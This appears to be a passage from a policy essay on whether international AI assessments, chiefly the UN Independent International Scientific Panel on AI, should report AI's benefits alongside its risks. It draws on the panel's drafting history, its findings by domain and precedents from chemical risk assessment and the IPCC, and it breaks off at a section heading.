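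Diplomats had started work on the Global Digital Compact before that report came out. Their first draft, from April 2024, provided for a panel to assess both risks and opportunities, according to CADE's *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available*, a summary by a civil society project on digital policy. The opening of the draft, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), may explain why it covers both when it states that "the misuse and missed use of digital technologies harms all of us". Missed use includes a clinic going without a tool that would have helped its patients. A government that takes this view will want scientists to study both.

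In the final Compact, governments said that the panel would promote scientific understanding through "evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments", in the wording reproduced in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*. (ITU is the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies.)

Opportunities were therefore part of the plan before governments began to negotiate the panel's detailed terms in January 2025. The Group of 77 and China, a coalition of developing countries, pressed for them in all three consultations before the first draft. In January the coalition said the panel should inform states so that they could "take advantage of the opportunities of AI" for sustainable development (Group of 77 and China, 2025). In February it suggested five topics under opportunities, two under governance and one under risks.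 The first topic under opportunities was using AI to meet the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 2030 targets on issues such as poverty, health and education. Some of the other topics under opportunities, such as mapping AI's current capabilities, could just as well have gone under risks. In March the coalition asked that the panel stay focused on sustainable development.

In *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), researchers at the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also backed an assessment of AI's scientific, technical and socio-economic "opportunities and risks".

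The wording changed several times before the final resolution. The February text in the table is from the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), in which the diplomats leading the talks summarised governments' views. The March text is quoted from the International Chamber of Commerce's comments on the draft (ICC, 2025), and the May text is from CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*.

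| Date | Document | What the panel would assess |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | "impact, risk and opportunity" |
| February 2025 | Elements paper | "opportunities, capabilities, impacts and risks" |
| March 2025 | First draft of the panel's terms | "opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts" |
| May 2025 | First revision | "opportunities, risks, and impacts" |
| August 2025 | Resolution 79/325 | "opportunities, risks and impacts" |

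The word "capabilities" was gone from the drafts by May, although the panel assesses them anyway. A disagreement about new research had more effect on what the panel can say about benefits. In February the Group of 77 and China wanted the panel to be able to commission studies where knowledge was lacking, particularly for developing countries. ICC wanted the text to state clearly that the panel would not conduct new research. From May the drafts described the panel's task as synthesising and analysing existing research, and the UN General Assembly kept that wording.

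Developing countries thus got an assessment of opportunities, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no mandate to commission research on them. This matters because the panel later found that most economic evidence comes from advanced economies, large firms and formal work, and may not apply where two thirds of the world's workers live. If nobody has measured what AI does for street traders in Lagos, for example, the panel can only point out the gap.

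The drafts also differ on whether to call the assessments "evidence-based". The second revision, which the United Nations (2025) issued in June, omits the phrase, but the United Nations text of 24 June restores it. The phrase is an especially useful safeguard when the panel reports opportunities, because they haven't happened yet and anyone can assert them.

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, so no voting record shows which governments cared about including opportunities and which merely accepted it. The Group of 77 and China clearly wanted opportunities included, but all governments had already agreed to that the year before.

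### What the panel means by "balanced"

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI promises a balanced analysis at the start of its executive summary, and defines this as "evaluating empirical data without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". This is a rule for judging evidence. A scientist who follows it would be as critical of a study that found chatbots relieve loneliness as of one that found they make it worse. The rule does not require equal space for benefits and risks, or a decision about which are greater.

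A rule of this kind makes sense because if the panel had to give both sides equal space, it would have to pad whichever side had less evidence. For example, it reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. The panel doesn't need to pair that figure with a benefit to be fair.

But the definition of "balanced" only covers evidence that the panel has chosen to discuss. The Safety Report could follow it perfectly while discussing only harms. The UN report covers both opportunities and risks because of its mandate and the panel's choice of subjects.

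The panel says it focuses on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, but doesn't explain how it chose them. Selecting for urgency probably favours risks. A new kind of cyberattack needs a response this month, while a better way to teach fractions seems able to wait, even though the children who need it will soon leave school.

The panel's leaders put more emphasis on risks when they presented the report. In the United Nations (2026) press release, Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Ressa said that on the present trajectory humanity "will fail to realize the gains it promises", and that the risks are "too high". Bengio described the limits of the evidence, which fits the panel's definition of balance. Ressa also judged how much risk is acceptable, which the panel as a whole does not do in its report. An official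 who read only the press release would not learn that the panel calls AI's potential benefits "enormous" in its executive summary.

### Benefits in the seven domains

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presents its evidence as eight general findings, followed by a review of seven domains. Only one of the findings, on the conditions that make AI useful, is mainly about benefits. The others cover subjects such as the concentration of AI development in a few companies and the spread of false information, although several also mention opportunities. The table uses the four degrees of inclusion to show how the panel handles benefits in each domain.

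| Domain | What the panel reports about benefits | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | Rapid progress in capabilities, but almost nothing on who gains from it | Acknowledgement |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | Measured gains and the conditions for them | Parallel account |
| Economy | Higher productivity on well-defined tasks, with no clear answer on who will profit | Parallel account |
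| Security, systems and environment | Defenders can use AI to find software flaws too | Context |
| Human rights, information and democracy | "Significant opportunities", with no measured example | Acknowledgement |
| Culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety | Less loneliness in the short term, and some uses in mental health care | Parallel account |
| Management, governance and reliability | Open models help developers to adapt AI to local farming and medicine | Context |

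The domain on science, health, education and agriculture has the most detailed evidence of benefits. In one country's national health app, an AI assistant was 93% accurate at sorting patients by likely diagnosis, compared with 85% for a similar foreign product. In Kenya, patients had better outcomes when health workers used AI for clinical support. In 12 countries, early warnings of food shortages triggered help before households ran out of ways to cope. The evidence suggests that such help can give families more varied diets and fewer skipped meals, though the benefit also depended on the cash or food that followed the warnings.

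Most of these gains come from task-specific AI, as the panel says in its main takeaway for the domain, while most of the risks elsewhere in the report come from general-purpose AI. A minister could therefore restrict the most capable general-purpose models without giving up AI screening for eye disease, which uses a different kind of system. The panel makes this distinction clearly in its opening chapter and adds that task-specific systems are easier to govern in high-stakes settings. But a reader of the executive summary could easily miss the distinction and conclude that restricting general-purpose models would mean losing the screening too.

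The panel reports AI's economic gains and harms together. It finds good evidence that AI raises productivity in well-defined writing, coding and consulting tasks, but considers it unresolved who will receive the gains. It also warns about "AI washing", meaning false or exaggerated claims about what AI can do, which it says is particularly acute in layoffs that companies attribute to AI. A company that blames AI for job cuts it would have made anyway makes the technology look both more productive and more harmful to workers than it is.

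The panel says little about benefits in the domain on security and the environment. It describes AI's environmental effects as almost entirely negative, including energy and water use, greenhouse gas emissions and electronic waste. It mentions efficiency gains only to say that "rebound effects" may offset them, as can happen when cheaper computing leads people to use more of it. An official looking for AI's environmental benefits would have to turn to the chapter on what makes AI useful, where the panel says that AI tools improved the monitoring of conflicts between people and wildlife by 65%, which helps conservation.

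The domain on human rights, information and democracy is the most lopsided. In its main takeaway, the panel says that AI creates both significant opportunities and structural risks, but the findings that follow are about harms such as surveillance, deepfakes and manipulation. The Safety Report had no mandate to cover benefits, yet it included the experiment in which conversations with an AI system weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. The UN panel has no comparable finding in this domain. A mandate to report opportunities evidently does not ensure that experts will report them in every domain.

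On child safety, the panel describes the benefits as possibilities but gives figures for the harms. It says that AI "could" enhance children's rights to information, education and expression if suitable safeguards are in place. Among the harms, it reports that an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images manipulated into sexualised deepfakes. This difference makes the harms look more certain than the benefits. They may be, but benefits for children have also been measured, as in the Turkish mathematics trial, which the panel reports under education.

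The panel treats AI companions more evenly. It writes that chatbots can reduce loneliness in the short term about as well as human interaction does. It also reports that studies have documented harmful responses in 9% of interactions when people use general-purpose AI for mental health support. These findings measure different things, so an official can't use them to determine whether a lonely person would be better off with a chatbot, but can see evidence on both sides.

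The report as a whole is an uneven parallel account of AI's benefits and risks. The panel never combines the two into an overall judgement, though it comes closer on some narrower questions. For example, it writes that banning all access to generative AI for minors would conflict with beneficial uses in education and healthcare, and would not protect adults. These points describe a drawback of the ban and a limit to what it could achieve, but a reader could easily take them as advice against it. The panel does not estimate how many children a ban would protect or how much they would lose, so even here it has not weighed the benefits against the risks.

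### Benefits that depend on skills, infrastructure and institutions

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a chain that runs from the technology through access, adoption and diffusion to economic outcomes. Access means people can use a system, for example over the internet. Adoption means they have built it into their work, which takes training, usable data and new routines. Diffusion is the spread of AI across firms, sectors and countries. A hospital can have access to an excellent system and still gain nothing from it if nobody on the staff knows when to trust it or if patient records are still on paper.

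The panel's best illustration is AI screening in India for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage that diabetes does to blood vessels at the back of the eye. People may notice nothing until they begin to lose their sight. A health worker photographs the eye, and software looks for signs of the disease. Patients who show signs still need a referral, a clinic they can reach and a doctor who can treat them. The panel reports that screening in India saved people's sight in combination with an existing care network that made sure patients received follow-up treatment.

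Some invented figures show why the network matters. Suppose that 1,000 people in a district have the disease, the software detects 90% of them, 80% of those attend a follow-up appointment, and doctors successfully treat 90% of those who attend. That makes 648 people successfully treated. In another district, the clinic is a day's journey away and only 20% attend, so the same software leads to successful treatment for 162 people. Perfect software would increase that number only to 180, while raising attendance to 80% would increase it to 648. A health minister in the second district should probably pay for transport before better software.

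The Indian programme is good evidence that AI can help within a working health system. It is weaker evidence of how much AI contributed, because the panel does not estimate how many of the same patients the network would have found without AI. Nor does the panel compare the programme with a similar one that lacked follow-up care. It does say more generally that AI has produced measurable health benefits where referrals, clinical capacity and follow-up were already in place and translation into local languages was reliable. That pattern may partly reflect where researchers work, since it is hard to study eye screening in a place with no eye clinic. But the reasoning behind it is sound, because screening can only save someone's sight if it leads to treatment.

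The panel finds similar conditions in other fields. In education, around a third of teachers used AI in 2024. Among those who did not, the reason given most often was a lack of knowledge and skills, so giving them a subscription would not have been enough. In industry, electricity reached factories decades before it clearly raised productivity, because owners first had to redesign their factories around electric motors. Economists call the equivalent pattern for AI a "productivity J-curve", in which firms spend money on training, data and reorganisation before their output rises. If that is happening now, weak effects on the wider economy today don't rule out large ones later.

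One of the panel's arguments for the importance of institutions is less convincing. The panel contrasts the fall in employment among young US workers in occupations exposed to AI with Danish data that show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. It concludes that the same technology can produce different outcomes under different institutions. That is plausible, but the panel does not say whether the Danish figures are for workers of the same age in similar occupations, so the difference might partly reflect which workers the researchers counted.

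Calling a benefit "conditional" can also become an excuse. Promoters can credit the AI if a programme succeeds and blame the institutions if it fails. The claim is testable only if somebody states the conditions in advance. The panel does this reasonably well for health, where an official can check whether a district has referrals, clinics and follow-up care before buying anything. It is vaguer about the economy, where the conditions include "organizational redesign" and it is hard to tell when a firm has done enough.

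Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, says in a UN press release that the benefits of AI "land where institutions, skills and data already exist". Developing countries pressed hardest for the panel to report opportunities, but they often have less of all three. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that a quarter of the world's population is offline and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. A government that read only about successful programmes could expect similar results at home and waste its money.

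The same weaknesses can increase the risks. The panel writes that the global South is disproportionately vulnerable to the misuse of AI because it has fewer resources to limit the damage. Models also produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, and safeguards may not fit local habits. The panel cites an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages. Harms may reach a poor country before benefits do, because a fraudster needs only a phone and a model to run such a scam, while an eye-screening programme needs cameras, trained staff, clinics and patients who come back.

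This is a strong argument for reporting risks and benefits together. A government could learn from a risk-only report that it is vulnerable to scams, and from a report on benefits that screening requires trained staff. But only experts who study both are likely to notice that the same investments, such as local language data, would make scams easier to stop and help clinics use AI better. The panel does not estimate how large this overlap is, and some investments will help with only one side, such as more eye clinics, which would not reduce fraud.

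### What the panel cannot conclude or may not cover

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives seven examples of subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. They include both good and bad effects:

- Productivity: whether gains on individual tasks will add up to gains across the economy.
- Work: how AI will change the labour market overall.
- Biological and chemical misuse: how large the danger from non-state actors is, and under what conditions it could lead to a deliberately caused pandemic.
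- The environment: how much energy, water and material AI uses over its whole life cycle, since there is no standard way to measure it.
- The supply chain: the full effects of AI production, from mining to the disposal of hardware.
- Governance: whether rules and voluntary codes work in practice.
- People and societies: how individual conversations with AI add up to effects on culture, civic life and social cohesion.

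The panel says current productivity studies are better at measuring how much AI reduces the cost of existing tasks than what it contributes to new goods, services and markets. An economist can time how long a lawyer takes to draft a contract with and without AI, but has no such comparison when AI leads to a service nobody offered before. Estimates based on existing tasks could therefore miss part of AI's benefit, as well as harms from new products.

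None of the seven examples is about health, education or farming, the fields in which the panel reports the most benefits. The omission is surprising because the panel writes that clinically validated tools can fail when their users overlook local infrastructure and socioeconomic conditions. Although the list is not meant to be complete, an official could conclude from it that the evidence in those fields is settled.

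The panel also leaves out military uses, because governments told it to. *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, by the digital policy news service Digital Watch, lists among the June 2025 additions a clarification that the resolution deals with AI in the non-military domain. The panel therefore does not address lethal autonomous weapons. It covers biological and chemical misuse by terrorists or criminals, but treats military uses of the same technologies as outside its mandate.

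This exclusion leaves out the danger that an autonomous weapon attacks civilians, and also any benefit that armed forces might claim, such as finding landmines more quickly. The omitted harms may be among the worst that AI could cause, so nobody should treat the UN report as a full inventory of AI's risks, let alone use it to calculate whether AI is good for the world overall.

### Reactions and later work

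Early reactions suggest that governments and researchers welcomed the inclusion of both opportunities and risks. In June 2026, before the report came out, the UAE Mission to the UN (2026) told the co-chairs that the planned themes seemed to cover the most pertinent issues well, and that expanding AI's opportunities would be among its priorities at the Global Dialogue. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a commentary published five days after the report, praises the panel for neither simply describing AI as a threat nor promoting technological optimism. The commentary is positive about nearly everything in the report, so its praise on this point is weak evidence. It does note that the panel's donors include the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, and argues that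 support from richer countries should not bring only their agendas.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has so far put risks first in its later work. Its September 2026 thematic brief, on the break-in at Hugging Face, was about losing control of AI, a reasonable choice because the incident was recent and serious. In July the panel had listed possible subjects for briefs, including the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance, and uses of AI in space, quantum technology, the law and financial markets. The briefs on uses could cover many benefits, but the panel has not proposed one on medicine or farming, where it found its strongest evidence that AI helps people. Its website says it will keep adding to its evidence through consultations and further briefs.

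## Focus, division of labour and the separation of science from decisions

The UN panel's first brief was about a risk. Three arguments support going further and writing a report only about risks: experts can go deeper if they cover less, other organisations already study AI's benefits, and weighing benefits against risks is a job for politicians.

### The argument from focus

1. Experts have limited time, and the officials who read their reports have limited attention.
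2. AI changes so quickly that experts must redo the assessment every year.
3. Experts who cover fewer subjects can study each one in more depth.
4. Risks are the subject on which governments most need that depth.

If all four premises are true, experts should spend their time on risks and leave benefits out.

Page counts partly support the claim about depth. In the latest Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues devote about eight pages to loss of control and seven to cyberattacks. The UN panel's report has 59 pages, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* (2026). Split equally, that would leave about eight pages for each of its seven domains, one of which covers both computer security and the environment. The Safety Report also includes capability forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios from the Organisation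 for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries. But breadth does not explain the whole difference, because the panel had only about three months, and the United Nations expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027.

Reporting benefits need not take much time from experts on risks, because the two subjects need different experts. An agricultural economist could write about crop yields while a security researcher wrote about cyberattacks. They would compete mainly for money, reviewers and the chair's attention. Readers' attention is harder to expand. If a minister will read only three pages, each finding about benefits in those pages displaces one about risks.

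The pace of change is a reason to work quickly, but a broad report need not be slow. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, typically takes five to seven years to complete an assessment. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, note that representatives of 195 governments approve the IPCC's summary line by line. The UN's AI panel, whose text governments do not approve, finished its broad report within those three months. Speed has a drawback, however. Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that the panel's briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

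Narrow assessments can also be slow. *Science and Decisions* (2009), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, found that major assessments of some chemicals took more than ten years. In one of its examples, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began assessing an industrial chemical, trichloroethylene, in the 1980s and did not expect to finish until 2010. Experts who study one subject can keep refining an estimate long after it is good enough for a decision, but more depth is useful only if it could change what a reader does.

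The premise that governments most need depth on risks is the weakest of the four. Pouget and colleagues write that many countries and companies care at least as much about AI's potential benefits as its risks, and that the countries worried about missing out include major powers such as China and France. Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A health minister in one of these regions may have to decide this year whether to buy a diagnostic system. The minister could learn from a risk-only report how such systems fail, but not whether patients do better with them.

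Decision-makers can also overlook what experts leave out. The 2009 committee found that chemicals nobody had properly examined had no influence on decisions, because the assessments did not describe their risks. At contaminated sites in the US Superfund clean-up programme, a few well-studied chemicals tended to drive the results. Officials could likewise treat an unreported benefit of AI as zero. This is less likely for AI than for an obscure chemical, since a minister hears about AI's benefits from many other people. How much the omission matters depends on whether those people have good evidence.

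### The argument from division of labour

1. Companies, ministries and economic bodies already study AI's benefits.
2. Researchers produce too little evidence about AI's risks.
3. Governments can combine the two kinds of evidence themselves.

On this view, an international body with a small budget should supply what others do not.

Companies spend heavily on AI research. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Google spent as much on its laboratory DeepMind alone as the US federal government allocated to non-defence academic research on AI, US$1.5 billion. Oweke writes that industry funding skews AI research towards commercial applications and away from AI's effects on society.

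But research that makes AI more useful is different from research on whether people are better off. The maker of a tutoring app knows how many pupils subscribe but may never test what they remember a year later. Companies measure some benefits, but they have products to sell. Pouget and colleagues point out that companies also keep much of the newest data on how people use AI to themselves. The OECD is more independent and has long experience of producing yearly expert reports, but its members are mostly rich countries. Since most economic evidence on AI also comes from advanced economies, the existing division of labour serves governments in rich countries such as France better than those in poorer countries such as Zambia.

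Two studies have counted papers on AI safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers generative AI papers from leading companies and universities, including Google DeepMind, Anthropic, MIT and Stanford. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers all papers accepted at a set of research venues. The shares they report are not directly comparable, because the studies count different papers and define safety differently.

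| Papers counted | Period | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| University papers on generative AI | January 2020 to March 2025 | 438 of 3,140 | 14% |
| Company papers on generative AI | January 2020 to March 2025 | 255 of 1,272 | 20% |
| All accepted papers at the venues studied | 2020 | 34 | 0.5% |
| All accepted papers at the venues studied | 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

Companies therefore gave a larger share of their papers to safety than universities did, which doesn't fit the simple idea that companies study benefits while academics study risks. Safety research has also grown quickly, and by 2025 it had overtaken AI ethics at the venues studied. It is still a small part of the field, and 6.4% may be far too little if AI could cause a catastrophe. These figures cannot show that researchers study benefits more than risks, because neither study counts papers that measure benefits. A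 paper that improves a model's mathematics, for example, studies neither benefits nor risks.

Evidence is also scarcer on some risks than on others. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* finds that companies concentrate on testing models and on alignment (getting models to do what people intend), and give low priority to governance and to risks that appear after release. *Whose Safety?* examines 3,307 papers on safety and ethics from the four machine learning venues that publish most safety research, and finds that only 30 focus on race. Experts who chose subjects that others neglect would have a reason to write about racial bias, but the Safety Report's team dropped bias when it narrowed the scope in 2026. The argument for filling gaps in evidence therefore applies to some subjects outside the Safety Report's present scope.

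### The proposal for two reports

Pouget and colleagues set out the most developed plan for dividing the work. It grew out of a July 2024 workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, held with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They argued that no single body could be fast, inclusive, rigorous and politically accepted at once, so they proposed a broad UN report on risks and benefits and a separate yearly report on the risks of advanced AI.

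| | UN report: proposed | UN report: what exists | Separate report: proposed | Separate report: what exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A wide range of risks and benefits | Opportunities, risks and impacts | Risks of advanced AI | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI |
| Control of the text | Scientists and governments together | Scientists | Scientists | Scientists |
| Timing | A cycle of several years | Yearly | At least yearly | About yearly |
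| Home | UN | UN | A permanent host, such as the OECD | UK AI Security Institute |

Governments thus divided the subjects much as the proposal suggested, but gave the UN panel more independence. Oweke writes that developing countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding the panel, and that richer countries fervently opposed this. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientist-led process at the UN could dilute the content on risks without gaining the political support that comes from involving governments.

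The UN panel's independence weakens part of their case for a separate risk report. They expected a UN report to be slow and open to political pressure, largely because governments would help to write it. The panel has been quick so far, and its choice of subject for the first brief does not suggest that it is playing down risks. They also thought the UN could not easily match the technical expertise of the British institute that supports the Safety Report, and that concern still stands. Even so, they wrote that if only one process were possible, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable.

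A division of labour can fail if nobody puts the results together. Pouget and colleagues suggested that the UN sign an agreement to request the yearly risk report for use in its own work, and that the two bodies share advisers and hold joint events. They warned against closer ties because a delay or dispute in one body could then spread to the other. Bengio's roles in both bodies link them, but shared staff have no duty to combine findings.

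Governments can combine findings from separate reports informally. Pouget and colleagues cite the Stern Review of 2006, an analysis of the economics of climate change for the British government, which influenced UN work without any formal arrangement. For AI, the obvious place to do this is the Global Dialogue. But suppose diplomats there read in one report that AI saves nurses an hour a day, and in another that models give unsafe answers to 5% of test questions. They cannot tell from these figures whether patients gain, because the two groups of experts did not follow the same patients using the same system.

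People who estimate risks need to know how others will use the estimates, even if they never study benefits themselves. For many effects of chemicals other than cancer, for example, EPA set a "reference dose", an amount that people could take in with no appreciable risk. Regulators could see whether a dose was above that amount, but not how many people would fall ill at different doses above it. Economists therefore had little basis for comparing the cost of a stricter limit with the illnesses it would prevent. The 2009 committee of the National Academies wanted EPA to tie these doses to a stated probability of harm, so that officials could make such comparisons.

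### The argument from separation

1. Estimating a risk is a scientific task.
2. Weighing a risk against benefits requires value judgements, which politicians should make.
3. If scientists also do the weighing, readers will have less reason to trust their estimates.

Scientists should therefore estimate the risk and stop.

The classic source for this view is *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually called the Red Book, by a committee of the US National Research Council, part of the National Academies. Congress had asked for the study after bitter disputes over chemicals, including asbestos and the sweetener saccharin. Some critics of the agencies wanted to move risk assessment into a separate organisation. The committee distinguished risk assessment, which uses evidence to describe effects on health, from risk management, in which officials weigh the options and choose one.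 It divided assessment into four steps, illustrated here with saccharin:

- Hazard identification: can saccharin cause cancer?
- Dose-response assessment: how does the chance of cancer change with the amount people consume?
- Exposure assessment: how much do people consume, before or after any restriction?
- Risk characterisation: how large is the resulting risk, and how uncertain is the estimate?

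Deciding whether sugar-free sweet food is worth that risk is part of risk management. The committee recommended a "clear conceptual distinction" between risk assessment and risk management. It warned that an assessment could lose credibility if political or economic considerations appeared to influence the science, even if they had not. An agency that wants to avoid an expensive ban, for example, may be tempted to choose assumptions that make a chemical look harmless.

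The National Academies committee behind the Red Book advised against moving assessment to a separate organisation. It compared agencies and found no clear evidence that such separation reduced political influence on assessments. It also thought separation would prevent useful conversations between assessors and officials. For example, assessors need to know which restrictions officials are considering so they can calculate how much of a chemical people would still take in under each one. The Red Book therefore supports keeping scientific findings distinct from decisions, which experts can do within one report.

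The committee also did not believe that risk assessment was purely scientific. Researchers often test chemicals on animals at high doses and must then choose a mathematical model to estimate the effects on people at low doses. Evidence may not settle which model is right, and a cautious choice can lead to a much stricter rule. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" and wanted agencies to write guidelines for them. According to *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, an essay on toxicology and engineering, safety factors often make it hard to keep assessment and management apart. A toxicologist who divides a harmless animal dose by 100 to set a limit for people is both estimating a danger and deciding how cautious to be.

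Choosing what to assess also requires judgement. In a report on describing risks, the National Academies give the example of chlorine. Experts can study a narrow class of compounds, such as dioxins, or treat chlorine itself as the hazard and consider thousands of compounds. The broader choice would matter far more to the chemical industry. Experts on AI make a similar choice when they decide whether "the risk" is a chatbot's false answers, the models behind all chatbots, or the race between companies to build those models.

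Philosophers disagree about how far such judgements undermine the ideal of neutral science. Brian MacGillivray reports that many philosophers and statisticians think risk assessors have a moral duty to consider the consequences of being wrong when they choose a method or accept a hypothesis. For example, an expert who says that a model "does not help novices build weapons" has decided how much evidence is enough, and people could die if the expert is wrong. MacGillivray defends value-neutrality as an ideal. He argues that the usual case against it assumes that assessors accept or reject hypotheses, whereas their main work is to measure risks, describe uncertainty and estimate what different actions would do. The expert could instead give a range of probabilities and let officials decide how much risk is acceptable. For new AI risks, however, there may be too little evidence to give a useful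 range.

The claim that politicians should weigh risks against benefits is mostly right, but experts can help. *Science and Decisions* (2009) suggested that economists review the analysis of economic effects, and that reviewers from several disciplines examine the risk and benefit-cost analyses behind different options. If a government says how much it is willing to pay to prevent one case of fraud, an economist can calculate which safeguard is worth buying, though the value judgement is still the government's. UN News (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres said at the launch of the UN panel's report that "the science is here" and that what to do with it was up to everyone. He then told governments not to wait. That advice came from a political leader, and the scientists did not have to put it in their report.

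The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation studies people's exposure to radiation and its effects. Pouget and colleagues write that it deliberately stays away from safety standards and the technology's economic benefits. They doubt this would work as well for AI, because radiation science is relatively stable and AI is much more involved in economic and security disputes. Their doubt is about winning political support, however, and the committee's example shows that governments can use a scientific assessment that leaves benefits to others.

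### Assessing the options

The 2009 committee kept the Red Book's distinction but wanted assessors to start somewhere else. They had usually begun with a sign of danger, such as a cluster of disease, and asked how likely and how serious the harm was. The National Academies committee wanted them to ask what could be done about the danger, and then use risk assessment to compare the options. It proposed three phases:

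1. Officials, assessors and other interested people define the problem and identify the options, usually including doing nothing.
2. Assessors plan the work, estimate the risk under existing conditions and under each option, and check that the results are good enough to tell the options apart.
3. Officials combine these estimates with other information, including costs, and make a decision.

Officials take part in the first phase so that assessors answer a useful question, but the officials' preferences must not distort the answer. The committee stressed this because it knew its plan might invite political interference.

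Suppose a government is deciding whether to let developers release open-weight models freely, require tests first, or ban the most capable ones. A traditional assessment might estimate how much these models help criminals. An assessment that followed the 2009 plan would estimate how much each rule would reduce that help, and officials would also need to know what researchers and small firms would lose under each rule. If officials saw only the effects on crime, the ban might look best because it would reduce the risk most.

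The 2009 report is a better precedent for studying the costs of safeguards than for surveying everything AI is good for. The committee mostly uses "benefits" to mean the reductions in risk from an option, such as fewer cancers. The chemical's usefulness would appear among the costs of restricting it. An AI assessment that followed this approach would therefore include an AI tutor if a proposed rule affected it, but could leave out an eye-screening system that no proposed rule affected.

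International experts would also find the plan harder to follow than EPA would. EPA is one agency with definite legal powers, whereas the UN panel writes for governments with very different options. A few could regulate the leading AI developers directly, while many can decide only what to buy and how to protect their own citizens. The panel could compare a few common options, but its choice of options would influence what governments considered.

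### What the IPCC does about costs and benefits

Like the UN panel, the IPCC describes its work as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. Its scientists are divided into working groups on physical science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation (limiting climate change by cutting greenhouse gas emissions). The IPCC therefore publishes estimates of both the danger and the cost of reducing it, but different experts write each.

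In *Climate Change 2022: Mitigation of Climate Change*, the IPCC covers the costs of mitigation and its "co-benefits", good effects other than limiting climate change. Burning less coal, for example, also makes the air cleaner. The IPCC reports that the health benefits of cleaner air can be worth about as much as mitigation costs, and possibly more. Most of the studies it assessed found that the global economic benefit of limiting warming to 2°C was greater than the cost of mitigation.

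The finding about 2°C is a way of weighing benefits against costs, although the IPCC attributes it to the studies and does not tell any government what to do. A government could accept it and still object that its own people would pay while others gained. The estimates also depend on contested values, such as how much harm to future generations should count today. The IPCC therefore goes further than a strict separation of science from weighing would allow. It can do so partly because economists have spent decades producing comparable estimates, which experts on AI lack for most risks.

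An AI assessment that followed the IPCC's example would report what safeguards cost and what else they improve, but it would not need a chapter on everything AI does well. The co-benefits that the IPCC reports come from measures to limit climate change, whereas AI's benefits come from the technology that creates the risk. A helpful chatbot is more like the heating and transport that people get from fossil fuels, which matter to the IPCC's mitigation estimates mainly through the cost of replacing those fuels.

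The IPCC also has political support that the AI panels lack, because governments approve its summaries and then find them harder to disown. But Pouget and colleagues mention accusations that political compromise has made the IPCC's predictions too optimistic, and Oweke writes that approval has become increasingly difficult. An AI panel that said benefits outweighed risks, or the reverse, would have to defend that judgement without governments' approval.

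### Which degrees of inclusion the arguments exclude

Under all three arguments, experts may acknowledge benefits and describe them as context for a risk or safeguard. The arguments differ on how much further experts may go in covering benefits.

| Argument | Parallel account | Net weighing |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | Excluded if it takes money, experts or readers' attention from more important findings on risks | Excluded under the same condition, because it needs evidence on benefits as well |
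| Division of labour | Unnecessary where others already provide good, independent evidence | Left to governments |
| Separation | Allowed | Excluded, unless governments supply the values or the experts only report what existing studies find |

The argument from focus is practical, so more money could weaken it. A separate team could write a second volume on benefits without taking security researchers away from their work, though somebody would still have to summarise both volumes in a form that a minister would read. The strength of the argument from division of labour depends on the subject. Experts could reasonably leave office productivity to the OECD and still report on AI in rural clinics if nobody else was studying it independently.

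The separation of science from decisions is a strong reason to let governments weigh benefits against risks, but not a reason to leave out an account of benefits alongside the risks. Whether AI screening saved people's sight and whether a chatbot's advice harmed people are both scientific questions.

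## Promotional content and the evidence for benefits

Companies that sell AI are often the first to answer questions about its benefits. They know how many people use their products, choose which trials to publish, and profit if officials believe the results. A minister who reads in an advertisement that a system diagnoses patients accurately will probably discount the claim, but may believe it in a report by UN scientists. The company can then quote the UN in its next advertisement. Critics can therefore argue that a safety assessment should leave benefits out, because a chapter on them would lend scientific authority to marketing.

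Published evidence of AI's benefits can mislead even when every figure is true. Suppose ten hospitals try an AI system and patients do better in three of them. If the developer publishes only those three results, a scientist who summarises them fairly will still mislead the reader. A commitment like the UN panel's, to judge data without undue optimism or pessimism, does not help if the panel never sees the unfavourable results.

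The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 386 references, mostly to academic papers and publications by public bodies, so readers can test this argument by tracing claims to their sources. A few striking claims show what kinds of error got into the report, but not how often the panel makes errors.

### The triage assistant

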